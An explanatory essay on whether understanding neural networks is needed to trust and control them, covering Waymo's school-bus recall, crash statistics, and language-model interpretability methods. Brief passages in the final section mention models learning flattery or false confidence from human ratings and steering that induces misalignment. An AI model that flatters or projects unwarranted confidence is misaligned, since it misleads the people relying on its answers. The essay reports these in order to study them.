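*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), a system from Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Tomov and his colleagues published in *Nature*. CW-Net explains a planning network by translating what goes on inside it into named concepts, such as "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" and "Close to Cyclist". The last stage of the system acts only on these concepts, so if the car brakes, one or more of them made it brake. A display shows which concepts are active.

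Like the intermediate design that Kim and Canny criticised, CW-Net has to make decisions in terms of concepts that people chose. The resulting loss in driving performance seems to have become much smaller. Tomov reports that CW-Net performed within 1 per cent of leading algorithms.

The researchers put CW-Net in a real car, with an experienced safety operator in the driver's seat, and tested it on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. They used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps.

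In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The operator assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a nonexistent stopped vehicle ahead. Tomov attributes this to the planner's training data and says the explanation helped the team predict and eventually correct the behaviour.

In another test, the car stopped correctly for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, so the safety operator became more cautious. A later analysis found that the separate safety system, not the planner, had braked.

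Removing the cone was enough to refute the operator's theory. The team then found a better one from the display, so they didn't have to test every other object nearby. The cyclist case is stronger evidence for looking inside, because someone who watched only the car's behaviour would have concluded that the planner could handle cyclists, and might have relied on it when the safety system was switched off. The operator could adjust his own behaviour after learning one fact about the planner, without understanding how it worked as a whole.

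A developer of the method reported these two incidents, so they show that such explanations can help, but not how often they do. Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful", which fairly describes the link from the concept to the brakes, but the link from the road to the concept remains opaque. The display could show that the planner had registered a stopped vehicle, but not what in the picture had caused it to do so.

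### Reasons in words

Some driving models generate explanations of their actions in ordinary language. For example, a model may output "slowing down for a cyclist" together with a command to brake. Such explanations are easy to understand, but Tomov warns that they may be inaccurate because they may have had no influence on the model's commands.

The cyclist test shows how a false reason could go unnoticed. The explanation "The car is stopping for the cyclist" would have looked right to anyone watching and been true of the car as a whole, but it would have been false of the planner.

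An engineer can check a stated reason by editing the cyclist out of the recorded pictures and running the model again. If the model is supposed to base its action on the sentence, she can also change the sentence and see whether the action changes.

Research on related models gives some grounds for doubting that a model's stated reason is the actual cause of its action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that robot controllers that combine pictures with written instructions are largely insensitive to changes in the instructions. One explanation it cites is that the large amount of visual information overrides the few words. This finding is about instructions given to a model rather than reasons it produces, but it shows that words and actions can be only loosely connected in such systems. A fluent reason is therefore weak evidence of a cause until somebody has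 tested it.

### Explaining a crash from outside

Other researchers explain failures without looking inside the controller. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues need only a simulator in which they can rerun a crash with some of the surroundings removed.

In their example, a neural network steers a car along a track with numbered obstacles, and the car hits obstacle 6. Rerunning the scene gives these results:

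| Obstacles on the track | Does the same crash occur? |
|---|---|
| All of them | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 form a *sufficient* explanation because they reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track, and no smaller subset of them does. Obstacles 1 and 3 form a *necessary* explanation because removing both prevents the crash, while removing only one does not. To generate more examples of the crash, an engineer should keep 3, 5 and 6 and vary everything else. Preventing the crash also requires knowing about obstacle 1, because either 1 or 3 is enough to send the car into obstacle 6 when 5 is present.

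With 19 obstacles there are 2¹⁹ selections, more than half a million. The program first uses 50 random removals to estimate how responsible each obstacle is for the crash. It then removes obstacles in order of estimated responsibility until the crash disappears, and leaves out of the explanation any whose removal made no difference.

Yaacov and colleagues tried this on 1,500 simulated failures in two driving simulators. The method always needed fewer runs than a search that starts with the smallest selections and works upwards, but the reduction varied. It took 2,076 runs instead of 2,816 on a short, narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, and 110 instead of 286 on a wider track with gentler shifts between lanes. The explanations also helped find similar scenes in which the car did not crash. In almost every setting, these scenes were closer to the original than those found by two rival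 methods.

The engineer learns what caused the crash, but the network that steers the car remains a black box. Moving obstacles 1 and 3 prevents the crash on this track but doesn't repair the network, which will use the same weights on the next track. The engineer gains a set of closely matched scenes, some with the crash and some without, which she can use to retrain the network or examine its internals.

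### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis were passing such buses, often after first slowing down or stopping.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Its software includes features that keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, and Waymo counts school buses as priority vehicles. These features had not caused the problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school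 bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

The fault came from combining an old feature with a new prediction method. The rule of moving out of a bus's way had been harmless as long as the system rarely judged a stopped school bus to be blocked. When the prediction method changed, the rule that depended on it failed, as the driver's rule for hills did when the car's engine lost half its power.

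The first case Waymo knows of occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers identified the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October, Waymo decided not to wait for the next regular release, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo counted 12 related traffic citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December.

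The recall report describes functions and priorities, but doesn't mention weights, neurons or other internals of a network. Public documents therefore contain no evidence that the repair relied on knowledge at that level, although Waymo's engineers may have examined more than they published. The engineers knew which function had changed and how another function used its output. This partial understanding of the mechanism was much easier to get because the software was divided into named functions. An end-to-end network would have had no separate function for clearing the way that the engineers could overrule.

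The update did not end the violations. The Austin school district in Texas had recorded 19 passes since the start of the school year, according to a letter published by NHTSA. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because some of the cars may not have had the new software until 17 November, and the district complained about the passes on 20 November.

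Later cases are harder to explain in this way. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported on 5 December that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service around schools, although the Texas authorities had asked it to. Early that month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director says that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026 the district's total was 24 violations. Assistant Chief Pickford, a district official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

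Waymo and the district also disagreed about the danger. In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, Waymo says the cars proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path. But the district described in its letter a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

One of the January cases had a different cause from the one in the recall. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered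 "No", and the car drove past. Four other vehicles had passed the bus while the Waymo was stopped, and another followed the Waymo past, but there were no crashes.

A person gave the wrong answer, and knowing the network's weights would not have revealed it. Knowing the software might still explain why it had to ask. The case resembles the track on which either of two obstacles was enough to cause the crash, because Waymo had removed one possible cause of the violation but another remained.

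Waymo has since looked for further causes by collecting examples. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was evaluating each incident, developing fixes and working with the district to record different lighting patterns and conditions. The Verge (2026), which reported this, also quotes Wendy Ju, an expert in human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech, who says it is hard to know what to design around without some understanding of everything that might happen. That is an understanding of streets and school buses, which an engineer could have in full without understanding how the network works.

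In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo said its software fix was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not ruled that the fix failed, and it treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

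Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March, a statement that also appears in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This can be true despite the later incidents, which may have happened mostly between November and March. A pass also does not always lead to a citation, and the one on 22 September did not. If the violations did stop in March, there is no public explanation of which of Waymo's changes stopped them.

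## How far testing can replace understanding

Waymo responded to its school bus violations partly by recording more buses, in different light and conditions. This is one of the two repair methods that Mucsányi and colleagues describe, testing a model and retraining it on its failures. Researchers have taken the same approach with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, publishing one set of difficult variants after another. Mucsányi and colleagues write that even "an infinite number of unit tests will probably not solve all our problems."

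They prefer to correct the cues that the model uses. In Pomerleau's Humvee, this would mean stopping the network from steering by the grass, instead of collecting pictures of bridges, then tunnels, then car parks. One such correction might cover many situations that nobody had tested.

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, expressed doubts about endless testing. When a network misses a road sign hidden by a branch, engineers ask for more pictures of hidden signs, and every new sensor needs new data for every condition. Cummings called this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering". She asked for clear criteria and certification before companies release such systems, which also means testing, but did not conclude that engineers must examine the model's internals.

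Correcting cues doesn't remove the need for tests either. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that engineers who control the cues need not check the model on each new set of pictures. But a network that can no longer use the grass might rely on fences instead, and the engineers would have to test for that.

Mucsányi and colleagues accept that harmless or well-proven systems may not need an explanation. Driving errors can kill, so a self-driving car can qualify for this exemption only by its driving record, and we can calculate how long that record must be.

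### Proof by driving

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. For a fleet that has had no deaths, the answer is:

miles needed = −ln(1 − confidence) / rate

The rate is the one the fleet has to beat. US drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 275 million miles would bring three deaths on average, and the chance of none at all would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. A fleet that covers this distance without a death therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower. The same formula gives the distance for other targets:

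| Target, with no such event and 95% confidence | Rate to beat | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths than US drivers | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |
| Less than half as many deaths | 0.545 per 100 million miles | 550 million |
| Fewer crashes with serious injury or death than drivers in Waymo's cities | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Fewer crashes with any injury than drivers in Waymo's cities | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |

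A single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

Researchers can get results much sooner by counting injuries instead of deaths, but they must then assume that fewer injuries mean fewer deaths. For human drivers in four US cities, about one injury crash in 70 is fatal. That ratio is a derived relation that depends on how people crash, for instance while drunk or speeding. Software would avoid drunk-driving crashes but might fail to detect an obstacle and hit it at full speed, so the share of its injury crashes that are fatal could be lower or higher.

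### The record of driverless cars

Waymo publishes the longest record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with fewer in Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. Some of the counts below follow from the percentages it gives:

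| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| With any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| – between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| – one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| – with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| – with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

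The first row is based on only three crashes. If the human figure is exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this row if it can't obtain the police report in time.

The total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires, but mileage alone does not complete the test, which also requires that nobody died. Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result.

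The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, did an independent analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes that operators of driverless and test vehicles had reported to the US government up to the end of 2024. Operators must report even tiny scrapes, which human drivers often leave unreported, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted doubtful cases as ones that would have been reported.

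After exclusions, the study counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 60 to 75 per cent, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. Waymo cars ran into the back of another car 91 per cent less often. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, but the interval for that estimate includes no difference. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers.

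There were no deaths in those 50 million miles. At the human rate, the expected number of Waymo cars in fatal crashes would have been about 1.1, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of recording no deaths.

Estimates of the human crash rate depend heavily on the choice of comparison group. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues used only police reports, from an urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76 per cent lower than even the lower human figure.

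Both comparisons measure Waymo against all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so they don't show how it compares with a careful driver. Both also exclude freeways. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. But that can't explain why airbags deployed so much less often, since Waymo's airbags work whether or not anyone is inside.

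The results are strong evidence against the textbook's conclusion about self-driving cars, at least for ordinary city driving. Waymo's software includes learned networks that nobody fully understands, yet its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the record doesn't show that testing alone achieved this. Waymo's engineers also know what each separate function of their software does, and remote workers help the cars in confusing situations.

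### New software and new cities

Kalra and Paddock's formula assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but an update can suddenly change that risk. Cummings cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Versions of the 737 had flown for more than fifty years, and people assumed that new control software did not need the scrutiny given to a new component. In her view, the software was not ready, even though the aircraft was mature.

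Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because splitting them up would make the results less certain. According to Quartz (2026), the fleet had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March. It adds about 50 million every three months. At that pace, a single release would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, but Waymo updates its cars far more often.

If a new release tripled the rate of serious crashes, the fleet would have about 1.7 in three months instead of 0.6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A general decline in safety would show up sooner in crashes with minor injuries, since there are about 34 of those in the same period. But a fault limited to one unusual situation might not show up in crash rates at all. The release that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, for example, led to no known collisions.

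Engineers who know how the software works can show that some earlier test results still apply after an update. If the update changes only how the car predicts other drivers' intentions, they can argue that earlier tests of how it recognises pedestrians still count. But they need to know how the functions depend on one another, because a change to one can affect another, as when a new prediction method affected an old rule and caused the school bus fault.

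A new city raises a similar problem. In the IIHS study, Austin was the only place where Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, with two crashes where human drivers would have had 1.9. But it had driven only 0.56 million miles there. By June 2026 it had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury rate was 84 per cent below its own local benchmark. In Atlanta, Waymo needed 5.4 million miles to show significantly fewer injuries and airbag deployments. Human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious injury or death over that distance, too few for a meaningful comparison.

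Waymo argues that each such success is evidence that its way of preparing a release will also work in the next city. That is reasonable, but none of its five areas has much snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations or other companies. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

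### Rare events and common causes

If a situation such as a horse on an exit ramp arises once in a billion miles, there is a 76 per cent chance that a fleet has never met it in 271 million miles. But if there are a hundred such situations, the fleet has probably had about 27 encounters with them, most involving a situation it had not met before. A low crash rate therefore reflects some ability to handle surprises.

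A fleet's driving record is much weaker evidence about a shock that affects every car at once. When one driver misreads a strange road sign, the next may read it correctly, but a thousand cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake. Their miles are therefore not the independent tests that the formula assumes. Similarly, a year of accurate ECB projections in 2025 did not show how accurate they would be after the Strait of Hormuz closed.

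A single rare event can also matter more than the average. In 2023, a vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The driverless car then dragged the pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues cite this as one of two crashes that were each enough to shut down a company's driverless programme.

### Certifying behaviour

Some researchers still think people should rely on evidence of behaviour. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that trust always concerns a *contract*, which states what a model should do, on what kind of cases, and what counts as success. For example, a contract might require a model to drive passengers around Phoenix with less than one injury crash per million miles. A *behaviour certificate* is any evidence about how the model behaves, such as a test on unfamiliar data or a mathematical proof that its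 design rules out certain errors. The model's trustworthiness is the probability that it will fulfil the contract, given the certificates.

Shen compares this with how people trust other machines. Doctors rely on electrocardiograms without knowing how the machines work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, then gradually stop. Shen concludes that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while understanding its internals is neither.

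When testers can draw many cases from the situations named in the contract, they can measure how well the model performs. Waymo is close to being able to do this in Phoenix, where its cars have driven 92 million miles. If the contract covers any city in any weather, testers have to infer the model's performance from other cases, and the certificates don't specify which cases are similar enough.

Permission to run a model on any input also doesn't make it practical to test them all. Kim and Canny's small steering network takes 38,400 numbers per picture. If each can have 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 92,000 digits. Testers have to choose a tiny sample, and knowing that a network steers by the grass would help them choose.

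Shen accepts that interpretability can reduce how much data is needed and can help when nobody can state the contract fully. The second case covers much of the concern raised in the textbook, since nobody can write an unforeseen shock into a contract. But Shen adds that people then have to decide whether to trust the explanation. Kim and Canny's heat maps show why this is difficult, because most of the highlighted patches had no effect on the steering.

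### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants people to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions where a readable model would do as well. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she objects to explanations that researchers add to a black box afterwards. She argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary, and that if an explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, users don't know which cases those are.

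Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. US courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS, whose formula is secret, to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Rudin and her colleagues found a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences that predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS.

The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk is a strong case for her view. The researchers noticed the error because they could read the model's rule. Tests on more records from the same hospitals would have seemed to confirm that rule. A trial that sent asthma patients home would have exposed the error, but patients would have died.

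Rudin's advice is harder to follow in driving, because a single camera pixel means nothing to a reader, unlike age or previous offences. She has also worked on readable models for images. The concept display that Motional tested brings part of her approach to cars, though the step from the camera to the concepts was still opaque.

### Schwartz and Golubeva

In his 2022 essay *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, by contrast, argues that interpretability is neither achievable nor necessary, according to Golubeva's *On interpretability in AI* (2022). He expects models to surpass human abilities as they grow, and asks why we should expect such machines to be able to explain things to us.

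Golubeva says she "maximally" disagrees, arguing that people build these machines and can engineer them to meet their own needs. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because engineers choose the training method but not the weights, and people have built many things before they could explain them.

Her better argument is that people who don't understand what determines a model's output can use it safely only where they can check that output against known answers. Her example is a model that classified X-ray images well for the laboratory that had supplied its training data but poorly for another. It had relied largely on the markers that laboratories put at the edges of their images. After researchers corrected this, its performance still varied with the imaging device, the size of the image and the patient's age and ethnicity.

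The example supports testing as well as understanding. Images from the second laboratory revealed the failure, and an experiment that removed parts of the input or model revealed the cause. Correcting that cause was not enough, and further tests were needed to find the remaining problems. Golubeva's choice between known answers and risk also leaves out answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Someone who can't find the prime factors of a large number can still check a machine's suggestions by multiplying them together. But a passenger can't verify a turn before the car makes it.

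Schwartz may be right that people will never completely understand the largest models. But partial understanding could still be useful, and finding the laboratory markers required only a small part of a complete understanding.

### What regulators ask for

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems, as UN News (2026) reported. The rules don't cover systems that only assist a driver, according to CTV News. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the main duties in the technical regulation. Manufacturers must manage safety through a formal system and document a safety case. They must also test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor and report on them after release.

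A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm article, notes that the draft regulation emphasised safety cases instead of setting a single performance figure. According to a GlobalAutoRegs session report, a co-chair of the group that wrote the rules said in March that the rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

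So the rules require more than test results. A safety case requires some understanding of the system, although the duties in the summary don't include explaining how a network reaches each decision. Waymo says its safety case includes an explanation of the system, its testing methods and the results. To argue that the tests cover the dangers, its engineers have to know what the dangers are and what the car does when a part fails. A June 2026 proposal would also require manufacturers to document the limits of each simulation tool, which matters because a simulator contains only the situations somebody put into it.

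Monitoring after release provides feedback in case the argument is wrong. The United States has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and in June 2025 it raised the damage threshold for reporting closer to the one for human drivers. But no national rule requires them to report how far the vehicles drive. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because the company publishes its mileage. Outside researchers can't tell from crash counts alone whether its competitors' cars are becoming safer.

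## Whether understanding a neural network makes it easier to control

Companies publish crash counts for their self-driving cars but few experiments on the networks inside them. Language models allow a more direct test of whether control requires understanding, because researchers can change something inside a copy of a model and see whether its answers change as they intended. If control does require understanding, knowing how a model produces an answer should show people where to change the model, and methods that ignore the inside of the model should fail.

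### Finding a fact and changing it

Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model may continue with "Seattle". To find out where it holds this fact, researchers use *causal tracing*, which Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* It has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and save the values inside every layer. In their example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
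2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that stand for "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put the saved values back at one place, usually a few neighbouring layers. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that place carries the fact.

When part of the network is restored, the share of the lost probability that returns measures how much of the fact that part carries. If the probability fell from 0.923 to 0.001 and restoring some layers raises it to 0.6, the share is (0.6 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 65 per cent.

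ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, builds on tracing results that showed the largest effects, on average, in fairly early layers. It therefore changes one block of weights in layer 6 of GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. Tests of editing usually replace a true fact with a false one, because success is then easy to see. For example, an edit might make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. A good edit also works when the question is reworded, and it doesn't change where the model places other Spanish universities.

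Hase and colleagues checked 652 facts one at a time. If tracing shows where to edit, edits at layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. Instead, they found a slight negative correlation (−0.13) at layer 6 and correlations close to zero at most other layers.

One reason is that ROME works at almost any layer. Its edits achieved 99 per cent of the largest possible gain in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. This leaves little variation in success for the tracing results to predict. But the tracing results also predicted little for other editing methods and for other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in success on average, and adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 per cent.

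Hase and colleagues suggest that a model gathers information about a subject over many layers, so a change in one layer can override what the others hold. Tracing finds where the information is, but not necessarily where an edit would work.

Tracing did help at a coarser level, by drawing attention to the last word of the subject's name, where edits work better on average than at other words. The experiments covered only short factual sentences and two models that are tiny by 2026 standards. Researchers have since mostly looked for parts smaller than layers.

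### Adding a direction

*Steering* changes a model's internal activity while it writes and leaves its weights alone. Suppose a layer's activity consists of three numbers instead of thousands. Over many cheerful replies they average (3, 1, 2), and over many neutral ones (1, 1, 3). The difference between the averages, (2, 0, −1), is a direction for cheerfulness. Steering adds a multiple of it:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

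Now the model is describing the weather, with activity (1, 4, 2). Suppose later layers write "lovely" if the first number is larger than the second, and "damp" otherwise:

| Strength | Activity | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 4, 2) | damp |
| 1 | (3, 4, 1) | damp |
| 2 | (5, 4, 0) | lovely |
| 10 | (21, 4, −8) | lovely |

A negative strength makes replies less cheerful. At a strength of 10, the first number far outweighs the others, and the model would write "lovely" in answer to almost any question.

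Steering a model this way requires access to its internals and a set of labelled examples, but not an understanding of how it produces cheerfulness. Without that understanding, the method can be unreliable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that a direction that works on some inputs may fail, weaken or even reverse on others, like the trailer driver's correction in the wrong direction.

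Persona vectors apply the same arithmetic to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a program that starts from a plain description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, and collects the model's activity with and without that trait. The vector is the difference between the average activity in the two cases. Engineers can subtract it to suppress the trait, or monitor the model's activity along it for changes.

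Engineers can also use the vector during training. Suppose new training data would push a model 2 units towards flattery. If the engineers add those 2 units while training, the weights don't have to change to supply them. When they stop adding the vector, the flattery disappears too. They only need to know which trait the data would encourage and which direction corresponds to it.

### Removing an unwanted cue

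Researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to find the combinations of neurons that match single concepts. Each combination, called a feature, is a direction in the model's activity. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used features to repair a classifier in the order the Tübingen textbook recommends, understanding it first and then fixing it.

The classifier predicted from short biographies whether each person was a professor or a nurse. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore score perfectly by using gender, and more data of the same kind would not have exposed this. The passenger who tried to learn what the pedal does while the car moved at constant speed had the same problem, because two different rules fit all the observations.

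Marks and colleagues first estimated how much each feature influenced the classifier's decisions and found 67 that mattered. They read texts that strongly activated each one and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to a person's profession, such as those that promoted words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero, which made the gender rule harder to learn, and then retrained the classifier on the same one-sided data.

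Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on larger models. The table gives their figures for the original model, Pythia-70M, and for Gemma-2-9B, which has more than a hundred times as many weights. The test data contain equal numbers of men and women in both professions, and the worst group is whichever of the four the classifier gets wrong most often:

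| Percentage correct | Pythia-70M, all | Pythia-70M, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, all | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9 | 24.4 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 89.0 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| Simple classifier on a few features | 84.0 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 91.0 |
| Classifier limited to named concepts | 83.3 | 67.7 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
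| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.4 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

On the small model, the repair did as well overall as training on balanced data, which the engineers were assumed not to have. Knowledge of the mechanism made up for the missing examples, but it had to be in a form people could understand. When Marks and colleagues tried the method on single neurons, they gave up because they could not tell what the neurons represented.

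On the larger model, the advantage almost disappears. The two simpler classifiers in the table also use recognisable concepts, without tracing which ones caused the decision, and they score within about a point of the full repair. Removing features without retraining works much less well on the larger model than on the small one.

Yin and colleagues also offer a faster way to find the relevant features, using statistics on recorded activity instead of interventions. On Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds instead of 908, not counting the time people spent reading features, and after retraining it reached 96.9 per cent. But correlations can mislead. In a smaller model, the method linked words ending in "-self" to hunger and thirst, probably because they often occurred in the same sentences. Yin and colleagues warn against treating the strength of a link as an exact causal effect.

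### Training as feedback

The usual ways of changing a model's behaviour involve none of this. In *fine-tuning*, engineers train an existing model further on examples of the answers they want. They can also have people rate the model's answers, then adjust its weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Both are feedback rules, because the gap between the model's actual and desired behaviour determines the next change.

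Take a toy model that gives either a polite reply or a curt one. People rate polite replies 1 and curt ones 0, so the average rating equals *p*, the probability of a polite reply. A single weight *w* determines it:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*))

With *w* at 0, half the replies are polite. The average rating rises with *w* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 here. With a step size of 4, the weight goes up to 1:

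| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 1 | 1.79 | 2.28 |
| Polite replies | 50% | 73% | 86% | 91% |

In practice, training uses the model's internals at every step, but no person has to know what any weight does. People can therefore have access to the internals without understanding them, although the textbook's term "black box" makes it easy to confuse access with understanding.

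Training a model on people's ratings has the weaknesses of any feedback rule, because it depends on what the ratings measure. If raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, the model will learn to sound confident. Ratings also don't measure how the model behaves on questions that nobody has asked it.

### Comparing the levers

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches in *AxBench*, a test of how well different methods can make a model include a chosen concept in its answers. They used two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts, one of which might be the Golden Gate Bridge. A steered model had to answer ordinary instructions and bring the concept in. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The three combine as follows:

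score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer given 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score 0, so a method can't get a high score by making the model just repeat the name of the bridge.

The last column of the table comes from a separate task, in which the methods had to recognise texts that contained the concept. There 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The steering scores average the results from two layers of each model:

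| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Recognition, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting: a written instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT: fine-tuning of internal activity | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning, on 20 concepts only | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA: fine-tuning of a few added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1: a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
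| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Prompting the model worked best, and its advantage grew with model size. ReFT-r1, the best steering method, learned its steering direction by training on the desired answers. Steering with features that researchers had already found and labelled worked much worse.

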